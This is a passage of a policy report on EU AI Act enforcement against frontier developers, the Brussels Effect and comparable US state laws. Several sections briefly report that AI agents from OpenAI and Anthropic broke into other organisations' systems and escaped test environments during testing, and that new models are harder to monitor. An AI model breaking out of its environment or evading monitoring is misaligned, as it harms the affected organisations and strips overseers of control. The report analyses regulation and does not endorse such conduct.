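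The Commission's lowest formal step is to request information under Article 91. It can demand the documents that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to judge compliance. With each request, the Commission must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

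The AI Office's first letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The title could mislead, because companies need not answer a simple request for certain AI systems the office supervises, as Mondaq explains. Providers of general-purpose models, however, must supply the information under Article 91, and the Commission can fine them if they do not.

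If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risk, even if it does not suspect a breach. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API (a software connection that lets outsiders send the model inputs and read its outputs) or other technical means, including source code.

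Articles 91 and 92 provide for access to documents and the model, but not for visits to the company. Mondaq reports that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people for some AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. The office may therefore have stronger powers over a chatbot than over the model inside it. The AP wrote more generally that the Commission reserves the right to interview staff during investigations.

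Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to change what it does. The Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representatives of foreign providers, but the article does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only when an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". On a strict reading, it must therefore evaluate a model before ordering better safeguards, though it can enforce Articles 53 and 54 without an evaluation.

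The Commission has ways around this. It can restrict a model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled, where this is "necessary and appropriate", and the text does not require an evaluation first. It can also accept a provider's offer to reduce a risk and make the offer binding by decision. A company under pressure might well prefer this, since the Commission can then declare the matter closed. Still, the Commission needs months of testing before it can ask for better safeguards, and can otherwise only threaten to remove the product. It may find neither option attractive in a fast-moving case.

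### What a fine could amount to

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules, fails to answer a request for information or gives a misleading answer, refuses access for an evaluation, or does not carry out a measure the Commission has requested. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

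The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €50 billion therefore faces a fine of at most €1.5 billion. For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is more than 3% of their turnover. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15%.

Because the maximum fine is based on the previous year's turnover, it is a smaller share of current sales for companies that are growing quickly, as frontier developers have been. If a company's sales have doubled to €50 billion, the maximum is 3% of €25 billion, or €750 million, which is 1.5% of its current sales.

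Removal from the market could cost a company much more than a fine. A company that makes over 3% of its sales in the EU would lose more revenue in a year of exclusion than it would pay in the largest possible fine, though it would also save the cost of serving those customers. If the company in the example made a fifth of its sales in the EU, it would lose €10 billion in revenue a year. But the threat of removal is harder to use, because European businesses that had built products on the model would lose it too.

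The Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply before it can impose a fine. The Court of Justice of the EU can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Which rules apply when

The Act entered into force in 2024, but its rules begin to apply in stages, according to a European Commission FAQ. Lawmakers changed some of the dates in 2026 through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus.

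| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, added by the Omnibus |
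| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems, postponed by the Omnibus |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, postponed by the Omnibus |

The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, but not enforcement of the duties on frontier models. The extra time for older models is of limited help to frontier developers, because they often replace their best models and each new model falls under the rules immediately.

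### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, told Soares that the timing was an "uncomfortable coincidence" and that Europe had stayed silent about the first of these intrusions. Researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

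The first formal requests for information went out within a month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and Mätzler to 24 August. The 24 August date is more likely, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August. The 29 August date falls on the weekend when Virkkunen wrote about them on LinkedIn, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

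There were two sets of requests, which many reports treat as one. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission withheld the developers' names at first, and AWP reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. According to ECO, the Commission asked these developers what safeguards they had, how they had used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release.

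The other set, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data or joined the informal talks. The Commission asked them for those summaries and for an account of how they comply with copyright law, so that number shows little about how widely it has examined safety. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests, which fits the Act's claim to cover every provider on the EU market, though getting a foreign company to answer is harder than sending it a request.

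On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, dates such questions to October, so there may have been an earlier round. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the companies replied on 24 November.

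In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report in October that the AI Office was "investigating" the two companies, but the word must have referred to this stage before formal proceedings.

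By early December, the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine under Article 101. Four months without any of these is weak evidence of reluctance. The law makes information requests the lowest step in enforcement, and the Commission has to collect facts before it can prove a breach in court. In this case it also has to settle how far the Act covers tests that a developer runs before release, which lawyers dispute. If the Commission opens proceedings in December or January, that will be within the period Touzet thought decisive.

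### How many people enforce the rules

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from about 35 to 145, mainly because they count different groups.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | Everyone in the AI Office, across six teams | Commission official, in Soares |
| 34 | The regulation and compliance team | Commission official, in Soares |
| 38 | The AI safety team | Commission official, in Soares |
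| About 35 | People working on enforcement | Touzet, in Soares |
| 36 | The unit that evaluates models | Stan |
| 38 | Additional posts for enforcement | Commission proposal, in Soares |

The figure of 36 comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and probably describes roughly the same people as the 38 in the safety team. Together, the compliance and safety teams have 72 members, about half the office. Fewer than 72 are available to work on frontier developers, because the compliance team also has to pursue dozens of companies over copyright and training data.

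The AP reported at the end of July that the EU was adding 38 people to the office. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. If the budget funds them all, the office will have about 183 staff.

Thirty-eight safety specialists could be enough to follow a handful of companies closely, and Touzet wants the office to concentrate on the few with the most capable models. The specialists could not repeat the companies' own testing on every new model. But the Commission can hire outside experts for evaluations, so in a single important case it could do more than its own staff could manage alone.

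### Whether the regulator can check what developers declare

Most of the process relies on self-declaration by developers, a practice that civil-society groups criticised in their open letter. A developer measures its own computation, chooses its risk tiers, runs most of its own tests and decides when an event is serious enough to report. The groups want better verification, and they want the Commission to escalate enforcement as far as fines and removal from the market if necessary.

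In law, the Commission already has much of what the critics ask for. It can demand the records behind a declaration, fine a company for a misleading answer, and have its own experts test the model. It also has sources other than the companies it regulates. The AP describes a tool that lets technology workers report wrongdoing confidentially. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can file formal complaints against its provider, as Mondaq explains, and the scientific panel can alert the Commission.

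How much these powers help depends on what the developer is declaring. Test results are probably the easiest to check, because an evaluator with access to the model can repeat a test or devise a better one. Claims about computing power are harder to check because the evidence is in the developer's own records of its training runs. A company that under-reported its computing power would risk a fine, but the AI Office would first need a reason to investigate.

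Incidents are the hardest thing for the AI Office to get information about. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the office as the law requires, but that it still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents have been doing. Penalties for false statements cannot produce information that a developer does not have, so for incidents the rules depend on how well companies monitor their own systems. The Commission asked about monitoring in August and November, which suggests that it is aware of this problem.

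The critics therefore have a stronger case about how the law is enforced than about the law itself. The Commission has so far used only its power to request information, and most of what it receives is a further account from the developer. An evaluation under Article 92 would let it test a frontier developer's claims against the model itself for the first time.

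## Do developers apply one market's rules everywhere?

Even if the AI Office enforced its rules perfectly, it would change only what developers do for European customers, unless the developers chose to do the same elsewhere. The substitution argument assumes they will, because one version of a product is cheaper than two. For frontier models, this is plausible for testing and documentation duties, which cost little to extend to other countries, but much less plausible for duties that would reduce a developer's sales abroad.

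### Bradford's five conditions

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) first set out the conditions under which market forces alone spread one jurisdiction's rules to other markets. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) is a shorter version. The jurisdiction needs a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict ones. It must regulate something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impossible or too expensive to follow different standards in different places. If that last condition fails, the jurisdiction can still regulate foreign companies that sell there, but market forces alone won't spread its rules to other markets.

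The relevant measure of a market's size is how much a company sells there compared with elsewhere. According to Bradford, an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars changed little for American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers adapted to it. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more after comparing three rough measures: Europe's share of AI spending in 2021 (about 20%), a Commission estimate based on software sales (22%) and the EU's share of world output (15%). The EU's share of a frontier developer's own sales could be quite different, but few companies would readily give up 15% of their sales. The incentive to follow EU rules is weakest for Chinese developers. Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in 2022 that the dominant Chinese technology companies mostly did not operate abroad,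 and that those that did already tended to have separate products for foreign markets.

The EU has the legal powers that Bradford's second condition requires, though the AI Office has few staff to use them. Bradford writes that EU capacity is most limited in foreign and security policy, where member states kept much of their authority. This matters more for frontier AI than for cosmetics, because governments increasingly treat the most capable models as a security issue.

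A rule spreads only if it is stricter than the rules elsewhere, and on AI the EU has been stricter than the US federal government. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* noted in 2025 that the United States had no binding federal AI law. Bradford points out that when jurisdictions are strict on different points, a company that cannot separate its markets may follow a combination stricter than any single regulator required. For example, a frontier developer might combine the EU's deadlines for reporting incidents with the outside audits that Illinois requires.

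The condition that the regulated target cannot move away holds fairly well. Bradford contrasts consumers, who stay in Europe whatever its rules, with capital, which can leave. The AI Act's duties apply to models sold in Europe, so a developer cannot escape them by training its model in Texas. Business customers are somewhat more mobile than consumers. For example, a multinational bank could have its New York office use a model that the developer withholds from Frankfurt.

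The remaining factor is how hard it is for a company to treat markets separately. Bradford distinguishes legal, technical and economic reasons for this difficulty, and mergers are her legal example. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. This stopped the deal worldwide, although the US authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. By contrast, if the Commission has an AI model withdrawn from the EU market, the developer can still sell it in the United States.

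Her technical example is Google, which she says adjusted its operations worldwide because it had trouble isolating European data. She warned that companies might later develop ways to separate their markets, and AI developers already can. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which was the highest-ranked model on one index of capabilities when it was released. Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web app, but European software developers got access through the API on the same day as American ones. Anthropic could delay the web app in Europe without delaying the API there or the web app elsewhere.

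Whether splitting is too expensive depends on the stage of production. Under EU rules on genetically modified crops, an American farmer who wants to grow both approved and unapproved varieties has to keep them apart from planting onwards, with separate fields, equipment, storage and containers. Some farmers therefore grow only varieties that the EU has approved, wherever they sell them. Film distributors, on the other hand, put region codes on DVDs and could choose different release dates and content for each region at little cost. Both examples are Bradford's, and a frontier model resembles both products. A developer trains it once for the whole world, at great expense, so a rule that affects training is hard to confine to Europe. Release works more like the DVDs. (A developer that publishes the model's files for download has less control, since anyone can copy them across a border.)

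### What a developer compares

Siegmann and Anderljung describe two decisions in sequence. A company first decides whether to stay in the market, and then whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere too. Both decisions come down to comparing the costs of three options:

- **Leave.** The developer loses the profit it makes in that market.
- **Comply there only.** It pays for compliance in that market, plus the cost of keeping a separate version for everyone else.
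- **Comply everywhere.** It pays for compliance in that market, plus the extra cost of extending compliance to the rest of the world. This includes sales it loses abroad if customers there prefer a version that does not comply.

A developer picks the cheapest option, so it applies an EU rule everywhere when extending the rule costs less than keeping a separate version. It pays for compliance in the EU either way, so that cost affects whether it stays in the EU market but not whether it applies the rule elsewhere.

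Suppose a developer makes €300 million a year from a model in the EU and €1,200 million elsewhere. The table gives its costs under four possible duties. All the figures are invented.

| Duty (invented figures, € million) | Leave | Comply in the EU only | Comply everywhere | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document the model and its tests | 300 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 10 + 1 = 11 | Everywhere |
| Delay release by two months | 300 | 50 + 2 = 52 | 50 + 200 = 250 | EU only |
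| Remove dangerous knowledge in training | 300 | 30 + 150 = 180 | 30 + 20 = 50 | Everywhere |
| Filter dangerous answers | 300 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 10 + 20 = 30 | EU only |

Developers extend the documentation duty to other markets because they have already run the tests and written them up. Giving another regulator the same file takes almost no work, slightly less than keeping two sets of records, and no part of the business has a reason to object to sharing it.

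The developer delays the model only in the EU. The two-month delay loses it €50 million, a sixth of its annual EU profit, and delaying everywhere would lose it another €200 million. Switching the model off by country costs only €2 million. Without that option, the EU market would be big enough to force a worldwide delay, because waiting everywhere would lose the developer €250 million, while leaving the EU would lose it €300 million.

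In the last two rows, the regulator is worried about the same danger, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. If it requires developers to remove the knowledge in training, a separate version for other markets would take a second training run, so developers apply the requirement everywhere. If it accepts a filter on the model's answers, developers can apply the filter only to users in Europe. Article 55 leaves the choice of method largely to providers, who will probably prefer the one that loses them fewer customers.

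A developer can therefore follow one market's testing rules for all its models without applying the resulting restrictions elsewhere. It could test a model once, find a serious risk, hold the model back in Europe and release it everywhere else. But it would then have written evidence of the danger, which might harm it in an American court or in the press. A careful developer would consider this before treating Europe differently, and if the danger were grave enough, the legal and reputational risk could outweigh the sales lost by holding the model back everywhere. The pressure to do so would then come as much from courts and public opinion outside the EU as from the EU itself.

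A developer that restricts its model worldwide also loses more customers if rivals sell an unrestricted one. Siegmann and Anderljung think this is less of a problem in a market with few companies, because the companies can settle on the same approach so that none falls behind. Their example is the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech, which big companies including Google and Facebook applied worldwide. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they compete hard on capability, and a precaution that makes a model less useful would be harder for them to stick to than deleting abusive posts was for those companies.

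### Two forecasts from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung based their forecast mainly on the AI Act's high-risk category, which covers uses such as medical devices and software for managing workers. The Commission expected this category to include only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. It estimated that the rules would add 6–10% to the cost of developing such a system, while a study it had commissioned estimated up to 17%. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to apply the duties on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity outside the EU too, particularly for medical devices and some worker-management systems. They expected little effect where markets are mostly national, as in credit scoring and government services.

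Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was likely for some foundation models, now usually called general-purpose models, depending on whether the final law covered them and whether compliance meant changing how companies train them. Lawmakers did add duties for such models, but a developer can meet most of them without training a different model for Europe. This removes the strongest reason Siegmann and Anderljung gave for a single worldwide version, the cost of splitting a product early in development. The weaker reason, that extending paperwork is cheap, remains.

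Alex Engler reached a more limited conclusion in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022). He distinguished AI built into international platforms from AI built for one place or one customer. LinkedIn's recommendation systems use data from a network of users that crosses borders, so the company could hardly follow EU rules for its European members alone. A firm that builds hiring software for individual employers already makes many different models, partly because of language differences. It might keep logs everywhere, since that is easy once the feature exists, but outside the EU it might skip expensive steps such as human oversight. Engler expected EU rules to have a stronger effect abroad on AI in manufactured goods than on most software because, he wrote, code is far more flexible than a conveyor belt.

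Under Engler's distinction, the frontier model itself looks like a platform, because everyone uses the same trained model. The filters, features and apps around it look more like local software. Engler's categories did not include general-purpose models, so applying them here extends his argument.

The two forecasts differ most clearly on chatbots. The draft law required companies to tell people that they were talking to a machine. Engler thought this notice would appear on websites worldwide, because adding it is trivial and nobody would build a separate chatbot to avoid it. Siegmann and Anderljung expected only a very weak effect, because a company can just as easily add the notice for Europeans alone. They are describing the same situation, in which either choice costs almost nothing and small factors such as habit or reputation decide. Siegmann and Anderljung mention one such factor,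 that people might see removing the notice elsewhere as dishonest.

Neither forecast can yet be tested on the high-risk rules, which received the most attention, because EU lawmakers have postponed them. Most transparency rules kept their date of August 2026, according to Forkast. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) describes one exception for systems already on the market by August 2026, which got until 2 December to make AI-generated content identifiable, for example with watermarks. A researcher could now easily check Engler's forecast about chatbots by opening the same service from Paris, Chicago and Nairobi and looking for the notice.

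One later argument would strengthen the case for applying EU rules everywhere, and another would weaken it. Crum argues that AI companies cannot create enough trust in their products on their own, so regulation is useful to them as well as costly. If customers abroad prefer a product that meets EU rules, following those rules everywhere could bring in money. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* observes that many countries want models trained on their own languages and cultures, and rules that keep their data at home. A developer that already makes different versions for different countries saves less from a single safety policy. In August 2025, Crum thought it was too early to judge the Act's effect empirically, so most of the evidence about companies comes from an older law.

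### What the EU's privacy law changed elsewhere

Supporters of the Brussels Effect most often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Siegmann and Anderljung rely on a Princeton thesis by Jeremy Colvin (2019), who found that 58% of popular websites gave US users the right to have their data deleted and to take it to another service. Without a figure from before the GDPR, it is hard to tell how much of this the regulation caused. California also passed its own privacy law in 2018, so some sites may have built these tools for Californians.

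They also cite a survey by the accountancy firm PwC, in which 68% of American companies expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on complying with the GDPR, and another 9% expected to spend more. The survey is good evidence that American companies wanted to stay in the European market, but it doesn't show that they gave anyone outside Europe better privacy.

Research on trackers is more relevant because it examines what websites did. Trackers are code that records visitors' behaviour, usually for advertising. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of this research, cites evidence that websites, including those for non-European audiences, cut their connections to outside technology providers after the GDPR.

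By contrast, *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) concludes that any spillover of European practice to websites outside the law's scope was limited. The study used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in the number of trackers where the GDPR applied with the change where it did not. It found that the law reduced the number by about 3.9 trackers. If websites outside the law's scope had also adopted European practice, this comparison would have hidden part of the effect. The study therefore also compared Europeans visiting EU publishers with Americans visiting non-EU publishers, the pair least open to this problem. Widespread spillover should have made the reduction in this second comparison larger, but it was smaller, at 2.9 trackers.

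These findings can be reconciled because a difference-in-differences estimate measures the gap between two groups and would miss a change that both made equally. If the GDPR led every publisher in the world to drop one tracker, the gap would stay the same. The study therefore shows that publishers did not treat everyone alike, which rules out a complete Brussels Effect on tracking but not a partial one.

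Two studies of internet users looked for the same spillover. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) found that after the GDPR, non-EU users' weekly visits to EU websites fell by 10% on average (from about 3.16 million to 2.84 million), while their visits to non-EU websites rose by 11% (from about 2.19 million to 2.42 million). If non-EU websites had adopted the GDPR for everyone, these users should have behaved similarly on both kinds of site. The authors conclude that spillover was neither complete nor dominant, though they note that some people may have switched from EU to non-EU websites. Visits are also an indirect sign of how a company handles data.

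*The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) tested for spillover by comparing websites by their share of EU users. Non-EU websites with many European visitors have the most to gain from treating all visitors alike, so any spillover should be strongest there. The comparison gave no cause for concern. All three studies were checking whether spillover had spoiled their comparison groups, not measuring the Brussels Effect, and they could have missed a small one.

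The mixed record roughly fits the cost comparison above. Once a company has built a tool that deletes a user's data, offering it to Americans costs little. But removing trackers for American visitors reduces advertising revenue on every visit, and many publishers seem to have kept them. On this evidence, frontier developers would extend their test reports to other countries more readily than precautions that reduce revenue.

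### Models that reached Europe late

Researchers at GovAI reviewed 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases, apparently combining the EU and UK cases. They attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

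Euronews (2026) reported the figure of 56 without qualification, but the researchers call their attribution tentative. They worked from public sources, and companies have reasons to publicly blame regulators for delays that have several causes. The study also had no formal peer review.

*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) found that the main regulatory barrier to release was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. But the study covers only ten months in which the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and it ends before the Commission could enforce them, so it provides little evidence about what developers will do when they can be fined.

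Companies did invoke the AI Act in at least one earlier case. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) listed three companies that had postponed AI products in Europe and the law behind each delay: the Digital Markets Act (an EU competition law) for Apple, the GDPR for Meta and the AI Act for OpenAI. According to CEPA, it was unclear how the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools applied to OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT and can recognise emotion in their speech. Věra Jourová, then a European commissioner, told CEPA that products might arrive one or two months later than elsewhere, or half a year later, but that Europe wanted to be sure they did people good.

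A delay in Europe alone is evidence against a de facto effect for the rule that caused it, because the company carried on as before elsewhere while it met the European rule or waited for it to become clearer. These delays match the second row of the table. Companies rarely leave altogether over such rules, since in 89% of cases the EU got the model at the same time as the United States.

However, the figures cannot show a Brussels Effect on release dates, because GovAI measured delays relative to the American release. If a developer held a model back everywhere until it had finished its safety report for the EU, Europeans and Americans would get the model on the same day, and the study would record no delay. Only evidence about how companies planned their releases could reveal the effect.

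Britain had fewer delays than the EU, even though its data protection law is broadly similar. The researchers think this is probably because the EU enforced its rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they apply to language models. If they are right, some of the delay came from uncertainty, which regulators can reduce without weakening the law. Delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK, though they gave some models only to selected organisations. The researchers thought that by then American security restrictions might be a greater obstacle to European access than European regulation.

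### Whether the law caused the change

Many developers already had the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul before EU law required them. A framework published or revised after August 2025 is therefore weak evidence of a Brussels Effect, even if it closely matches the Code of Practice. The experts who drafted the Code could see what companies were already doing and may have based the Code on it, which would also explain the match.

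Counting public documents is also an unreliable way to tell where developers apply their precautions. A company cannot usefully publish a safety framework for Europe alone, because anyone can read it, so every published framework looks global. The Code requires developers to send reports on individual models to the AI Office, but the public may see a shorter version or none. A developer could therefore publish longer model reports while applying the underlying precautions only in Europe, or improve its testing everywhere without changing its public reports.

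Other pressures also pushed developers in the same direction. American states were passing their own laws, customers wanted assurances, and in the summer of 2026 agents broke out of test environments, which would have led any sensible company to revise its safety procedures even without EU law. Isolating the EU's influence requires finding a feature of EU law that these other causes do not share.

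Small arbitrary details are useful for tracing a developer's practices to one market's rules. The Code gives companies five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. If a developer adopted the same deadline for telling authorities in Japan or Brazil, without any law there requiring it, the EU would be the obvious explanation. A general promise to report incidents quickly would be weaker evidence, because a developer could have many other reasons to make one.

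The threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations allows a similar test. Models slightly above and slightly below it should be about equally dangerous, but the law presumes systemic risk only for those above. If companies tested the models above the threshold much more thoroughly, and applied the resulting safeguards in every country, general concern about safety would not easily explain the difference. But frontier models are few, so there may not be enough near the threshold for a reliable comparison, and developers could adjust their training to stay below it.

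Researchers could also compare developers that earn a lot in Europe with those that earn little there. If the EU's rules are the cause, the first group should have changed its worldwide practice more after August 2025. If both groups changed at the same time and in the same way, a common cause such as the summer's incidents would be more likely. Companies differ in many other respects, so following each one over several years would help.

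Such tests might miss an effect that matters for safety. A developer that wrote its framework voluntarily in 2024 might later want to weaken it under pressure from competitors. If EU law prevents that, the law has made a difference even though the published framework stays the same. Evidence of this effect would come from what developers do when they have a strong reason to abandon a commitment. A company that relaxed a precaution in the United States but kept it for European users would show that the law had only a local effect. If the company kept the precaution everywhere, and its internal records gave the cost of a separate European version as the reason, that would be about the most direct evidence possible of a Brussels Effect. Few outsiders will see such records, though the Commission might find some in the documents it requests.

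## Have other lawmakers adopted similar duties?

Three American states now impose duties comparable to the EU's. California enacted its frontier law in September 2025, New York signed one that December and rewrote it in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Where lawmakers demand much the same as the EU, a developer gains little from keeping laxer safety practices for those markets. But the state laws are a de jure effect of EU regulation only if legislators modelled them on the EU's rules. The drafting history suggests that legislators drew mostly on the companies' own safety frameworks and California's example, and less directly on the EU.

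### Three state laws beside the EU's

The table compares the EU's duties with those in three state laws. California's is SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, most of which the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced. Illinois's is SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

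| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Large frontier developers, with nearly the same definitions |
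| Which risks? | Severe risks such as weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, plus large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or loss of control | As in California | The same kinds of risk |
| Published framework? | The AI Office receives it under the Code; a public version may be a summary | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes |
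| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit? | Outside testing of models under the Code, with exceptions | No, but developers disclose how far outsiders took part | No, but developers disclose how far outsiders took part | Yes, every year |
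| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |
| Start date | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the Illinois deadlines, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's two-stage start.

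The laws differ most in their penalties. The EU's maximum fine grows with a developer's turnover, while California's is $1 million per violation, which a large developer would hardly notice. The state laws rely more on publicity and on making companies keep their own commitments. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make materially false statements about doing so. If its framework says it will withhold any model above some risk threshold, as companies promised in Seoul, and it releases such a model anyway, California's attorney general can sue.

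The developer can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 sets no standard that a framework has to meet. The European Commission can find a framework inadequate, whereas California can only check whether the developer followed it.

In other respects, the states require more than the EU's Code does. California and New York require large developers to send a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment (using a model inside the company), normally every three months. New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement naming their main owners. They must also pay for the office that supervises them, which can add reporting requirements by regulation. Under the New York law, as under the AI Act, companies take on duties by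 doing business in the jurisdiction.

### What nine frameworks have in common

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules in *Toward a Federal Framework*. Six were state bills: the three above, California's vetoed SB 1047 of 2024, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a model law proposed by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it at least in redacted form, assess each model's dangerous capabilities, and take measures against the risks they find.

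The rules differ in scope. SB 1047 would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, while SB 53 and RAISE cover developers alone. The EU also covers risks to society, such as mass manipulation, and counts a single death as a serious incident. The states reserve "catastrophic risk" for more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The EU also covers more models. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the EU's presumption covers about 18 models and the states' threshold covers three. The real gap may be smaller, because developers seldom publish how much computing they use and the California and New York laws count fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

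The revenue test further narrows the reach of the state laws. A developer with revenue below $500 million that crosses the computing threshold must still report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but it does not need a safety framework. The Commission can designate smaller models regardless of the developer's revenue, so the EU's law is better suited to a case like DeepSeek's R1, a capable Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million to train.

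### Where the duties came from

Few of the more arbitrary choices in the EU's text appear in the state laws, which suggests that state legislators did not work from it. The states' threshold is ten times the EU's and follows President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The states also left out societal risks and capped fines at fixed sums. California's 15-day deadline matches the longest one in the Code, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because 15-day deadlines are common. New York's 72-hour deadline is one that regulators already use for data breaches.

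The EU also borrowed from others. CSIS says Biden's threshold became a benchmark for the officials negotiating the AI Act. The legal scholar Almada (2025) points out in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* that the Act's definition of an AI system came from the OECD.

Copying between the states is much easier to establish. The California and New York legislatures each declared that their own state "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", in findings that otherwise match almost line by line. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had objected that the legislature's bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto it unless she could replace the whole text with California's. MultiState's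 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a compromise that used much of California's wording and kept several New York provisions.

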